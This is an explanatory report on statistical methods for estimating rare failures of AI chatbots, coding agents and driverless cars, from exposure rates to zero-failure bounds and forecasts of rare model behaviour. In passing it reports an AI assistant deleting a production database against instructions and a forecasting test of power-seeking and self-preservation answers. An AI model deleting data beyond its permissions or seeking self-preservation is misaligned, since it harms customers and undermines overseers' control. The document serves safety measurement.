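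They also calculate a weight for each class. The analyst gives every estimate an uncertainty factor, u, such that the true value has a 95% chance of lying between the estimate divided by u and the estimate multiplied by u. Here u is 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure, both rough judgements. A computer repeatedly draws random values from these ranges and classifies each draw, treating a trend of less than about 5% as flat. The final weights are 58.6% for Mitigating, 31.6% for Unclassifiable and 9.8% for Escalating.

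The 58.6% is lower than the probability that chatbots became safer per conversation. With these inputs, harm per conversation falls by more than the 5% band in about 82% of draws and rises by more than that in about 14%. The method then reduces the total weight of the four trajectories to reflect disagreement about the direction. It takes the difference between the shares of draws going up and down for exposure, which is almost 1, and multiplies it by the same difference for harm per exposure, which is about 0.82 − 0.14 = 0.68. The remaining weight, about 32%, goes to Unclassifiable.

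The calculation samples harm and exposure independently, although Mengesha and colleagues obtained harm by multiplying exposure by the undesired share. If they overestimated the number of users by 50%, harm and exposure are both 50% too high, and the error cancels when one is divided by the other. The fall from 60% to 33% therefore depends almost entirely on the three percentages in step 4. The user counts affect it only through how they spread conversations across the months.

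### Where OpenAI's numbers come from

The 0.15% and most of the evidence for the undesired shares come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It warned that because these conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the figure a lot, and that its detection has to accept some false positives. If OpenAI wrongly flagged 0.05% of users, that would account for a third of the 0.15%. Mengesha and colleagues apply this one figure to two years, which assumes that users in early 2024 had such conversations as often as users in late 2025.

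To measure the share of undesired answers, OpenAI used more than 1,000 test conversations about self-harm and suicide. Its automated graders judged 91% of answers from the October version of GPT-5 compliant with the behaviour OpenAI wanted, compared with 77% for the August version. These results are close to the 92% and 80% that Mengesha and colleagues use. They had to estimate the figure for GPT-4o, the older model, because OpenAI reported some results only as charts or relative changes.

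That estimate matters most because the 60% for GPT-4o covers all of 2024 and more than half of 2025. In a separate comparison, clinicians found 52% fewer undesired answers from the October model than from GPT-4o. A 52% cut from 60% would leave about 29% rather than 8%. The two evaluations may have used different conversations, so the figures don't necessarily conflict. If 29% applied from August 2025 onwards, the undesired share for 2025 would be a little over 40% instead of 33%, so the rate would still have fallen, but by much less.

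The definition of an undesired answer is also loose. OpenAI counts answers that do not fully comply with its guidelines. These may include answers that discourage self-harm but omit, for example, a helpline. Mengesha and colleagues ask only about answers that encourage self-harm or fail to discourage it. The clinicians agreed with one another on 71 to 77% of answers across OpenAI's mental health topics, so they often disagreed about which answers to count.

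OpenAI selected test conversations that were likely to provoke bad answers, and it says the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". The totals of 2.4 million and 4 million come from applying those rates to all relevant conversations, so they are probably too high, perhaps by a lot. If ordinary conversations go wrong a tenth as often as the test conversations, the totals become 240,000 and 400,000.

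The trend still holds despite this problem if the gap between hard and ordinary conversations is about the same for every model. OpenAI's figures offer some support for that. On the hard tests, noncompliant answers fell from 23% to 9% between August and October, a drop of about 61%, and OpenAI estimates that the rate in real use fell by 65%. But the 65% figure doesn't cover the change from GPT-4o to the first GPT-5, which is the larger one in Mengesha and colleagues' estimate.

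OpenAI's share of chatbot users fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years, so applying its figures to all chatbots means extrapolating to a growing number of conversations on other services. Google had not released a comparable figure for Gemini, the second-largest service, as of May 2026, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Role-play services may differ from ChatGPT more than Gemini does. Character AI had 45 million monthly users in 2025, is popular with teenagers, and offers characters that tend to agree with users. Most of the high-profile suicides that people blame on a chatbot involve teenagers.

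A rough test is to assume that the other services also started at 60% and did not improve. The share of undesired answers across all services in 2025 would then be about 43%, so ChatGPT's improvement would still lower the average. But the other services' starting point is unknown. If their rate of undesired answers was far lower than ChatGPT's in 2024, the growth in their share of use would have changed the average by an amount that can't be calculated from OpenAI's data.

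The case is reasonable evidence that ChatGPT's answers improved, and weaker evidence that chatbots as a whole became safer for people in distress. The totals in the millions depend too much on the test conversations to use as estimates of harm. OpenAI or any other provider could get much better evidence by having people grade a random sample of its ordinary conversations about self-harm from each period.

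### Choosing the exposure

A developer with its own logs can usually count exposure exactly, but it still has to choose what to count. The coding agent's 2,005 estimated failures divide between two versions as follows (all figures invented):

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 1,400 | 605 |
| Sessions | 1,000,000 | 600,000 |
| Tool calls per session | 20 | 12 |
| Tool calls | 20,000,000 | 7,200,000 |
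| Failures per thousand sessions | 1.40 | 1.01 |
| Failures per million tool calls | 70 | 84 |

Version B fails 28% less often per session and 20% more often per tool call. Both results are correct, because

failures per session = failures per call × calls per session.

Each of B's calls is 1.2 times as dangerous, but B makes 40% fewer calls per session. Its risk per session is therefore 1.2 × 0.6 = 0.72 times as high, a 28% reduction.

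Whether exposure is counted in sessions or tool calls can change the trajectory class. If versions A and B ran for the same length of time, exposure fell from A to B on both measures. Harm per session also fell, which makes the class Receding, but harm per tool call rose, which makes it Concentrating.

Which rate to use depends on the question. A customer who wants to know how likely a session is to end in lost data needs the rate per session, while an engineer who wants to know whether the new version chooses commands more carefully needs the rate per call. An even better denominator for the engineer is the number of commands that can delete or overwrite something. If the denominator included every call, a version could lower its failure rate just by reading more files, which can't destroy data.

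Rates per session can also mislead if sessions with one version accomplish less. Suppose customers need two sessions with version B to finish a job that took one session with version A. The risk is then about 2.02 per thousand finished jobs for B and 1.40 for A, so B is worse for the customer as well. If the logs show when a job is complete, the rate per job is the best answer to the customer's question. If they don't, the team should give the rate per session and say that it assumes sessions with the two versions accomplish about the same amount. None of these denominators corrects for any change in the types of task between versions.

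The choice of unit also makes a large difference outside coding. OpenAI reports possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of weekly users but 0.01% of messages. Someone who writes one worrying message among hundreds of ordinary ones counts fully in the first figure but barely affects the second. In a separate post on recognising context in sensitive conversations, OpenAI adds that signals of risk can be spread across messages. Counting individual messages can miss these cases, so the conversation or the user is a better unit for them.

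Reporting failures per unit of exposure is also safer than reporting exposure per failure. Waymo, the driverless-car company, gives an example from a checklist for crash studies. If one car drives 1,000,000 miles per crash against a benchmark of 750,000, and another drives 500,000 against a benchmark of 250,000, both beat their benchmarks by 250,000 miles per crash. But the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile than its benchmark, and the second has 50% fewer.

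### When failures come in clusters

A rate is uncertain because chance affects the number of failures. The usual model for counts is the Poisson distribution, which assumes that events occur independently and has a variance equal to its mean. Failures are often not independent. For example, a customer whose nightly script makes the coding agent delete the same folder can produce 90 failures in a quarter, but these provide much less evidence about the agent than 90 independent failures would.

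In the disengagement study by Pan and colleagues, allowing for clustering removed the evidence that Waymo's cars had improved. For each company, they model the expected number of disengagements in a month as

expected disengagements = miles driven × exp(α + βt),

where t is the month, α sets the initial rate and β is the monthly change in the logarithm of the rate. Including miles in the formula makes it a model of disengagements per mile. Waymo had the most disengagements of the four companies, 224, but the lowest rate, at 0.083 per thousand miles. Zoox had only 58, but the highest rate, at 0.593.

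Waymo's apparent fall of about 2% a month corresponds to a β of −0.021. To check for clustering, Pan and colleagues compared each month's observed count with the count expected under the model. They squared each difference, divided it by the expected count, then divided the sum of these values by the degrees of freedom (the number of months minus the number of fitted quantities). The result, called the dispersion, should be about 1 under the Poisson assumption. For Waymo it was 2.03, so the variance of the counts was about twice what independent events would produce.

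Waymo averaged about nine disengagements a month. If disengagements were independent, the count in a typical month would differ from the expected number by about three. With a dispersion of 2.03, it differs by more than four, so a run of lower counts is weaker evidence of improvement. Pan and colleagues account for this by multiplying the standard error of β by the square root of the dispersion, which increases it from 0.011 to 0.016.

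Even with the smaller error, the evidence of a decline is weak, because the 95% interval for β runs from about −0.043 to just above zero. With the larger error, the interval runs from about −0.052 to 0.010, so the rate may have fallen by as much as 5% a month or risen by as much as 1%. Dispersion was even higher at Pony AI (2.99), but its rate fell by almost 14% a month, so the decline is still clear after the correction.

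The correction widens the interval but doesn't explain why the events cluster. Pan and colleagues mention changes in the fleet and routes as possible reasons. Monthly totals don't show whether a few vehicles caused a bad month. An earlier study of the same kind of data modelled each vehicle's repeated disengagements separately. A coding-agent developer could do the same for each customer to see whether a high rate is widespread or due to a handful of accounts. The disengagement files come from DR-AIR, a public repository. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (Zheng, Clark and colleagues, 2025) introduced it because academic researchers rarely have access to companies' reliability data.

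Clustering could change the comparison between the agent's two versions. Version B's failure rate per call is 1.20 times version A's. If the failures are independent and the team treats its counts as exact, the 95% interval for this ratio is about 1.09 to 1.32, so B is worse per call. With a dispersion of 4, the interval would be about 0.99 to 1.45, and the two versions might be equally good per call. B's advantage per session is larger and would remain at this dispersion. The team should calculate the dispersion, for example across weeks or customers, before it says that one version is better.

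### Driverless-car crashes

Crash counts for driverless cars have risen because the cars are driving more, which is the first explanation an analyst should check. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 crashes with injury or property damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025 in reports to the US road safety regulator. Most involved only property damage. They estimate that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles while the count nearly doubled. Their method gives this case a weight of 91% for "Mitigating".

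The crash counts are tier 1 evidence, although the regulator warns of duplicate and incomplete reports. The mileage is much less certain. For 2025, Mengesha and colleagues estimated Waymo's total miles from its public announcements and scaled them up to the whole industry. Waymo's share was 49% by one source and 68% by another, so they averaged the two results. The 2025 rate would be about 4.4 crashes per million miles using only the 49% share and about 7.5 using only the 68% share, both below the 2024 estimate.

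A falling crash rate doesn't show whether driverless cars are safer than people. For that, an analyst needs the rate at which human drivers crash in similar conditions. Waymo publishes such a comparison, most recently for 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. The figures are in vehicles involved in crashes per million miles:

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
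|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |

The previous edition (Waymo, 2026) covered more than 220 million miles through March and gave reductions of 94%, 82% and 82%, so the results have been stable as the mileage has grown.

The human benchmark comes from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the areas where Waymo operates. Waymo counts only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where it does not yet have enough miles to compare. Human crash rates differ between cities, and the benchmark for any reported injury is 6.71 in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix. An average across all drivers could therefore make a company look good or bad because of where its cars are. To account for this, Waymo weights the benchmark according to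 where in each city its cars drive.

The crash rates for Waymo and for human drivers also need to use the same unit. A collision between two human drivers is one crash but involves two vehicles, and both vehicles' miles are in the denominator. When a Waymo car hits a human driver's car, only the Waymo car's miles are in Waymo's total. Waymo points out that the US rate in 2022 was about 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles per million miles with the 1.9 figure would make its cars look worse than they are, so the benchmark also counts crashed vehicles.

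People also fail to report many crashes to the police. Waymo adjusts for this by raising the human rate for crashes with any reported injury, using a national estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. Waymo makes no correction for crashes with airbag deployments or serious injuries. If police records also miss some of those crashes, the comparison understates Waymo's advantage on these two outcomes.

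Other differences remain. Waymo can't adjust for time of day using police records and mileage data, and the benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars. A benchmark of all drivers is appropriate for comparing Waymo's cars with current traffic, but not with a sober driver in a new car. Waymo cites an insurance study, conducted by Swiss Re in collaboration with Waymo, that partly addresses this. Across 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than all drivers and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. Analysts have also noted as a limit that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

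Waymo's confidence intervals assume Poisson counts, but clustering is less of a problem here than in the disengagement trend. If the variance were twice the mean, an interval would be about 40% wider, which is unlikely to matter for an 82% reduction based on hundreds of expected crashes. The serious-injury result depends on far fewer crashes. The published reduction implies about three for Waymo, compared with 58 expected at the human rate. Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it has not driven enough miles to test for a difference.

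Waymo made this comparison about its own product, so it faces the conflict between access and independence that Lin and colleagues describe. It reduces the problem by publishing its mileage, the identifiers of its crash reports and the data behind its adjustments, which lets outsiders repeat the calculation and try other benchmarks. A coding-agent developer could publish session counts and failures by version in the same way. It would have more trouble finding a human benchmark, because there is no equivalent of police crash records for programmers' mistakes, such as deleting the wrong directory.

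## What few or no recorded failures can show

Waymo's cars have driven 271 million miles, which is still too few to compare their death rate with that of human drivers. The coding agent's safety team has a similar problem with the failure it fears most, the permanent loss of production data (data that a customer's live service depends on). In the invented quarter, the team found no such loss in its 1,600,000 readable sessions, but the true rate could still be above zero. If the agent caused one permanent loss in every 5,000,000 sessions, a set of 1,600,000 sessions would contain no losses about 73% of the time.

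### The bound for zero, one and two failures

Suppose that every session has the same probability p of ending in a permanent loss, and that sessions don't affect each other. Each session is then clean with probability 1 − p, and all n of them are clean with probability (1 − p)^n. This probability gets smaller as p increases. The upper bound is the value of p at which it reaches 5%, because with any higher rate a clean record would be a coincidence of less than one in twenty:

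(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.00

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small.

If the team has recorded one failure, it needs the probability of seeing no more than one. For small p, this depends only on the expected number of failures, m = np. The same approach gives the bound for two failures:

| Failures recorded | Probability of seeing no more than that | Upper bound | With 1,600,000 sessions |
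|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | e^−m | 3.00/n | 1.9 per million |
| 1 | e^−m × (1 + m) | 4.74/n | 3.0 per million |
| 2 | e^−m × (1 + m + m²/2) | 6.30/n | 3.9 per million |

The 95% describes the method. If assessors used it on many systems, no more than about one in twenty of their bounds would be below the true rate. The probability that this agent's rate is below 1.9 per million also depends on what the team had reason to believe beforehand, so it may not be 95%. A rate of 1.9 per million is also not negligible, since at two million sessions a quarter it would mean about 15 permanent losses a year.

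### When the true rate can exceed the bound

The derivation assumes that sessions are independent, that the failure rate is constant, and that the team would notice every loss. Clustered failures violate the first assumption, and an update to the agent can violate the second. If the team would notice only half of the losses, the 1,600,000 sessions provide only as much evidence as 800,000 would with every loss noticed, and the bound doubles to 3.7 per million. Half is plausible for the coding agent because the detector misses a fifth of failures and the logs rarely show whether a customer had a backup.

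The bound is much higher if the team has reviewed only a sample. Suppose reviewers have read 300 of the 4,800 flagged sessions, or one in 16. Since the detector flags 80% of failures, the reviewers would have seen only 5% of any failures. The record then provides as much evidence as 80,000 sessions in which every failure would have been found, and the bound is 37 failures per million sessions.

Choosing the category after looking at the data also makes the bound too low. Suppose the team tracks 100 kinds of serious failure, and each occurs four times a quarter on average. In any given quarter, about two of the 100 will have no cases by chance. If the team reports a bound of 3/n for those two, it understates both rates. It can avoid this by deciding which failures to report before it counts them.

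The bound also covers only the kind of use in the record. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, propose a way to include other uses. In their example, a car must recognise stop signs on German roads, and the probability of a dangerous miss must be no more than 0.002, with 99.99% confidence. In a test on 100,000 images of stop signs, the system passes if it misses fewer than 149. But the car may cross into France, or Germany may redesign its signs. Because nobody can test all such situations, Kläs and colleagues count every use outside the intended conditions as a certain failure:

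overall bound = bound from testing × (1 − share outside) + share outside.

If 0.05% of uses are outside, the test has to show a rate of about 0.0015 instead of 0.002, so the car can miss only about 105 signs.

When failure rates are very low, this term can be larger than the rest of the bound. If just one session in 100,000 involves a task unlike any in the coding agent's logs, the bound rises from 1.9 to about 12 per million. The bound counts all those sessions as failures, which is surely too pessimistic for a coding agent, but the clean record gives the team no basis for choosing a lower number.

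A more basic objection is that software doesn't fail at random. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) points out that a hardware part can fail at random, for example because of radiation, whereas a software failure has a cause in the design. It concludes that measuring software safety through random failures is infeasible and doesn't help engineers find the design problem. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) accepts that a program is either correct or incorrect, but argues that its errors still appear at random times because its inputs come from an unpredictable environment. Language models add further randomness because they can respond differently to the same prompt.

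A failure rate is therefore meaningful, but it describes the agent and its users together. If the agent always destroys data on one unusual storage system, its failure rate depends on how many customers use that system, and could rise sharply if a large customer installed the system. Khlaaf is also right that the bound does not help anyone find the fault.

### How much clean operation a low rate requires

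To show that the agent causes permanent losses in fewer than one in 10,000,000 sessions, the team needs about 30,000,000 sessions without such a loss. At 1,600,000 readable sessions a quarter, this takes almost five years. A single loss raises the requirement to about 47,000,000 sessions. Even an agent that meets this target can easily fail the test. If its true rate is one in 20,000,000, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000,000 sessions without a loss.

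Engineers faced this problem long before modern AI. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered flight software that may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. That means an average of about 10 billion hours between failures, so observing even one would take about 1.1 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. A popular chatbot can have 30,000,000 conversations in a day, so rare failures appear sooner, and its developer's main difficulty is finding them.

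Butler and Finelli also examined reliability growth models, which use a program's repair history to predict how reliable it is now. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed six bugs. If this trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the flight requirement. Finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing, because each remaining bug causes failures less often than the one before. The results for five other programs ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

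Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a clean period implies about the future. They assumed a constant failure rate and an observer with no prior knowledge of it. After a clean period of length t₀, the probability that the system runs for a further period t without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

If t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has only even odds of running for another 1,000 without one. For 95% confidence, the further period can be at most 1/19 as long, or about 53 hours. After 1,600,000 clean sessions, the coding agent has even odds that the next 1,600,000 will also be clean, but only a 20% chance that the next 6,400,000, a year's readable sessions, will be.

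The "even odds" result also helps judge statements that a new AI model has run for several weeks without a serious incident. If nothing else is known about the model, it has an even chance of running for the same number of weeks again without one, provided that use stays at the same level and someone would have noticed an incident.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the zero-failure bound to driverless cars. In 2013, 1.09 people died on US roads for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no deadlier than that, a company would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% would require recording about 96 deaths. If the cars are as dangerous as human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion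 miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

Ten years later, Waymo's mileage is close to 275 million miles, but that is enough only if nobody dies. With one death, Waymo would need about 435 million miles, and with two, about 578 million. Kalra and Paddock were right that companies could not prove safety by test driving before launch, since Waymo drove most of its miles with paying passengers. Injuries are much easier to study. Human drivers cause about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without an injury would be enough.

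### Conservative Bayesian inference

A team usually knows something about its system before it looks at the failure record. To use this knowledge in Bayesian inference, the team assigns a probability to each possible failure rate. These probabilities form the prior, which the team then updates using the record. But few teams can justify a probability for every possible rate.

Peter Bishop, Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues developed conservative Bayesian inference for this situation. The assessor states only the part of the prior that evidence supports. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with that part gives the most pessimistic answer.

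Suppose that design reviews and tests justify 90% confidence that the coding agent permanently destroys production data in at most one in 10,000,000 sessions. The team wants to know how confident it can be, after 1,600,000 clean sessions, that the rate is at most one in 1,000,000. The most pessimistic prior puts the 90% at exactly one in 10,000,000, the highest rate consistent with the team's initial confidence. It puts the other 10% just above one in 1,000,000 because, of all the rates above that limit, these make a clean record most likely.

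At the lower rate, a clean record has a probability of e^−0.16, or about 0.85. At the higher rate, it has a probability of e^−1.6, or about 0.20. The team's confidence after seeing the record is therefore

(0.90 × 0.85) / (0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.20) ≈ 0.97.

Without a prior, the same record supports only a bound of 1.9 per million at 95% confidence. The clean sessions raised the team's confidence by only seven percentage points, to 97%, so most of that confidence comes from the prior. If the team had started with 50% confidence, it would have finished with 81%.

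The main objection is that the starting confidence may have no good basis. Littlewood and Strigini show that an assessor who has tested a system for only a thousand hours essentially has to believe from the start that its median lifetime is a million hours in order to claim so afterward. They accept such a belief only if it has a scientific foundation, and they doubt that a developer's faith in its methods qualifies.

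If the team wants to claim a failure rate of one in 10,000,000 instead of one in 1,000,000, the conservative method guarantees only 90% confidence, however many clean sessions the team observes. This is because the most pessimistic prior puts the doubtful 10% just above the lower rate, where a clean record is almost as likely as at that rate. To guarantee more, the team has to justify another part of the prior.

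### Near misses as precursors

The coding agent can permanently destroy production data only if it deletes the data and nobody can restore them. The team can therefore estimate each step separately:

rate of permanent losses = rate of deletions × share of deletions that nobody can reverse.

Suppose the logs show 40 near misses, or 25 per million sessions, in which the agent deleted production data without authorisation and the customer restored everything from a backup. None of the 40 deletions caused permanent loss, so the upper bound on the share that nobody can reverse is about 3/40, or 7.5%. Multiplying 25 per million by 7.5% gives about 1.9 per million, the same bound the team already had. The number of near misses cancels out, so counting them doesn't lower the bound.

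The team gets a better estimate only if it has other evidence about recovery. For example, customers may have run 500 database-restore drills, five of which failed. If backups fail as often after a real deletion, the estimated rate of permanent losses is 25 per million × 1%, or 0.25 per million. Using the upper bound on the drill failure rate, about 2.1%, gives 0.53 per million.

This estimate holds only if whatever causes a deletion doesn't also make recovery harder. An agent with permission to delete a database may also have permission to delete its backups, which a drill leaves untouched. The worst losses may also involve no obvious deletion. An agent could slowly corrupt records for months until every backup contained the corrupted version.

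The same problem arises when someone multiplies the failure rates of several safeguards. Littlewood and Strigini discuss systems that run two independently written programs and compare the results. In experiments, such programs failed together more often than chance would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for any program. Pan and colleagues cite similar evidence for AI agents built on the same model. If a coding agent and the model that checks its commands each make a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 cases, they will both fail once in a million cases only if their mistakes are unrelated. If they share a model, they could fail together at a rate much closer to one in 1,000.

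Near misses are still useful for finding problems. If unauthorised deletions rise, the team can see that something has changed long before it could detect a change in permanent losses.

### Pooling similar systems

A developer with ten similar agents could combine their records. If each has completed 1,600,000 clean sessions, the total is 16,000,000, and the upper bound on the failure rate falls from 1.9 to 0.19 per million. But this bound applies to the average rate across the ten agents. One agent could have a rate of 1.9 per million while the others never fail, and the combined record would be as likely to be clean as if all ten had a rate of 0.19. To apply the 0.19 bound to a particular agent, the developer must assume that all ten have about the same rate.

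Littlewood and Strigini identify two sources of error in such reasoning. The sample may not represent its population, and the new product may not belong to that population. Two programs can share a developer, programming language and purpose but fail in different ways, and there is no accepted measure of how similar they are. An assessor could give the other agents' sessions less weight. Counting each as a tenth of a session would make the bound in this example about 1.0 per million, but the choice of a tenth is only a judgement.

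A developer's good record with its methods adds only limited assurance about its next product. Suppose a developer has used the same methods for ten products and all ten have met their reliability target. Assuming no prior knowledge of the methods' success rate, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that the next product will also succeed at (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n successes. For ten successes, this is 11/12, or about 92%. The remaining 8% chance of missing the target is far too high if a miss could be catastrophic.

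A team that pools sessions from other systems also has to include those systems' failures. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions a case in which an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. If a team counts failure-free sessions from comparable products but omits this case, its upper bound on the failure rate will be too low. The team can't simply add the case to its total either, because nobody has published how many sessions Replit's assistant completed.

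### Forecasting from the most dangerous prompts

A log usually contains only one answer to each prompt. A prompt with a harmless answer in the log may still produce a harmful one in one run out of 10,000. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines a prompt's elicitation probability as the probability that an answer to it shows a given behaviour. If the developer still has the model, it can estimate this probability by running the same prompt many times.

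Jones and colleagues use the most dangerous prompts in a small sample to forecast how dangerous the worst prompt in a much larger set will be. They convert each prompt's elicitation probability q into a score, −ln(−ln q), which increases with q. Under extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, one broad family of distributions has a useful property: plotting the logarithm of the share of prompts above each score gives nearly a straight line once the scores are high enough. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to higher scores.

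The straight line means that −log q for the worst prompt shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. In an invented example, the team measures the first two rows and forecasts the others:

| Number of prompts | −log₁₀ q for the worst prompt | Chance of a harmful answer to it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6.00 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4.00 | 1 in 10,000 |
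| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 |

−log₁₀ q falls by a third from 100 to 1,000 prompts, so the forecast reduces it by a third at each later step. Small errors grow with each step. If the second measurement had been 1 in 32,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the final forecast would have been about 1 in 340.

Prompts that are each very unlikely to produce a harmful answer can together make one likely. If users send 100,000 prompts and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. Jones and colleagues forecast this total risk as well as the risk from the worst prompt, using measured values for ordinary prompts and forecasts for the riskiest ones.

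To test the method, the researchers took 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances and generated 100,000 prompts for each, asking how to make it. For two Claude models and their base models, they used samples of 100, 500 or 1,000 prompts to forecast the risk from the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they can make a developer think a model is safe when it isn't.

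The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for the simpler method. If the 1.7 average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Of the forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten. A developer could reasonably use the method to decide which behaviours to investigate first, but should not treat a single forecast as an upper bound.

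Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary of the study, also describes a test on multiple-choice questions in which a model could choose to seek power or preserve itself. The average error in the forecast probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for simpler methods. A multiple-choice answer is much easier to measure than an agent's behaviour over a long task, so this result may not apply to agents.

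The method assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the sample, so it does not cover attackers who change their approach after each refusal. A new kind of customer could also send worse prompts than the line predicts. In most of the misuse tests, the researchers calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword instead of judging whether whole answers were useful to an attacker. This is quick but only approximates the danger.

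Cost is a further problem for the coding agent's team, because repeating a two-hour coding session 10,000 times is expensive, while running a chatbot prompt that many times is relatively cheap. The team would also need a copy of the customer's files as they were at the time, which it mostly doesn't have.

### Later work on rare behaviour

Several newer studies try to reduce the number of runs or improve the forecasts. Importance sampling is an alternative to extrapolation in which researchers deliberately make the rare behaviour more common, then correct for having done so. If they make a failure 1,000 times more likely in their sample, each one they find counts as a thousandth of a failure. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) compared the two approaches on small language models. It preceded the forecasting method of Jones and colleagues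 and covered a narrower case, the probability that a model produces one specific word or word fragment.

Pernice and Aranguri estimate how often Qwen 3 4B misbehaves by combining it with a version that has had less safety training and behaves harmfully more often. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* reports that this takes 30 times fewer runs than ordinary sampling. Developers often have such versions of their models, but outside assessors usually don't. The approach would also be less efficient for failures that safety training introduced, because the version with less of that training would not show them more often.

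*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tested forecasts on 7,725 prompts, made by paraphrasing 309 original prompts 25 times each. The researchers used 30% of the prompts to forecast the worst cases in the other 70%, and the forecasts were close to the observed risk. This was an easier test than Jones and colleagues used, because the forecasts covered a set only 2.3 times as large as the one they were based on. If the researchers split the prompts without keeping paraphrases of the same original together, most prompts in the larger set also had paraphrases in the smaller one.

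*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead trains the agent so that its worst cases are easier to forecast. The method repeatedly splits the training tasks into a small set for making the forecast and a larger one that stands in for deployment. If this works on real tasks, a developer could learn more from a small test. But a predictable agent can still be dangerous, so the developer would also have to check that the training had not made the worst cases worse.

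Such methods are still needed when models are tested on realistic prompts. OpenAI has a simulation that estimates how often a model misbehaves on prompts like those in deployment, but its estimates become less precise when a behaviour is sufficiently rare, according to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026). The zero-failure bound also applies to simulated conversations, so 100,000 of them with no failures cannot rule out a failure rate of 30 per million.

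### When a few failures do most of the harm

The average harm per failure can be very uncertain even when the failure rate is well known. The coding agent had an estimated 2,005 failures, with a range of about 1,680 to 2,320. Suppose an ordinary failure costs the customer $200 and a permanent loss of production data costs $10 million (both figures are invented). In a quarter without a permanent loss, the average cost per failure is $200. In a quarter with one, it is about $5,200. If such a loss happens once every ten quarters, the long-run average is about $700, which the team would not observe in any single quarter.

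Statisticians say that losses like these have a heavy tail, which means that very large values are rare but not rare enough to ignore. A common model is the Pareto distribution, in which

P(loss > x) = (x₀/x)^α,

where x₀ is the smallest loss and α determines how quickly large losses become rarer. The average loss is αx₀/(α − 1). It equals 3x₀ when α is 1.5, 6x₀ when α is 1.2 and 11x₀ when α is 1.1. When α is 1 or less, the average is infinite.

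To use this formula, the team has to estimate α, which is difficult with few losses. If the true value is 1.2 and the team has data on 100 losses, a typical 95% interval for α runs from about 0.97 to 1.44. The average loss could be as low as about 3.3x₀, or it could be infinite. Real losses are limited by how much a customer has to lose, but the average then depends on a maximum that nobody has observed.

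Collecting more data reduces the error of an average slowly when losses follow a Pareto distribution with α = 1.2. Halving the error takes about 64 times as many observations, compared with four times as many for ordinary measurements. The team's quarterly average is also usually too low, because most quarters don't include one of the largest losses.

Rabanser and colleagues base a safety score on the product Pan and colleagues use, frequency times average severity. They leave this score out of their overall reliability average because safety violations are a "tail phenomenon", and an average could hide the risk from an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%.

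Such an agent can also have a high safety score. Rabanser and colleagues give low, medium and high severity the values 0.25, 0.5 and 1. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks therefore gets the same score, 0.99, as one that commits a high-severity violation in 1%. These values keep the average stable only because they count a high-severity violation as just four low-severity ones. In the coding agent's case, one permanent loss does as much harm as 50,000 ordinary failures.

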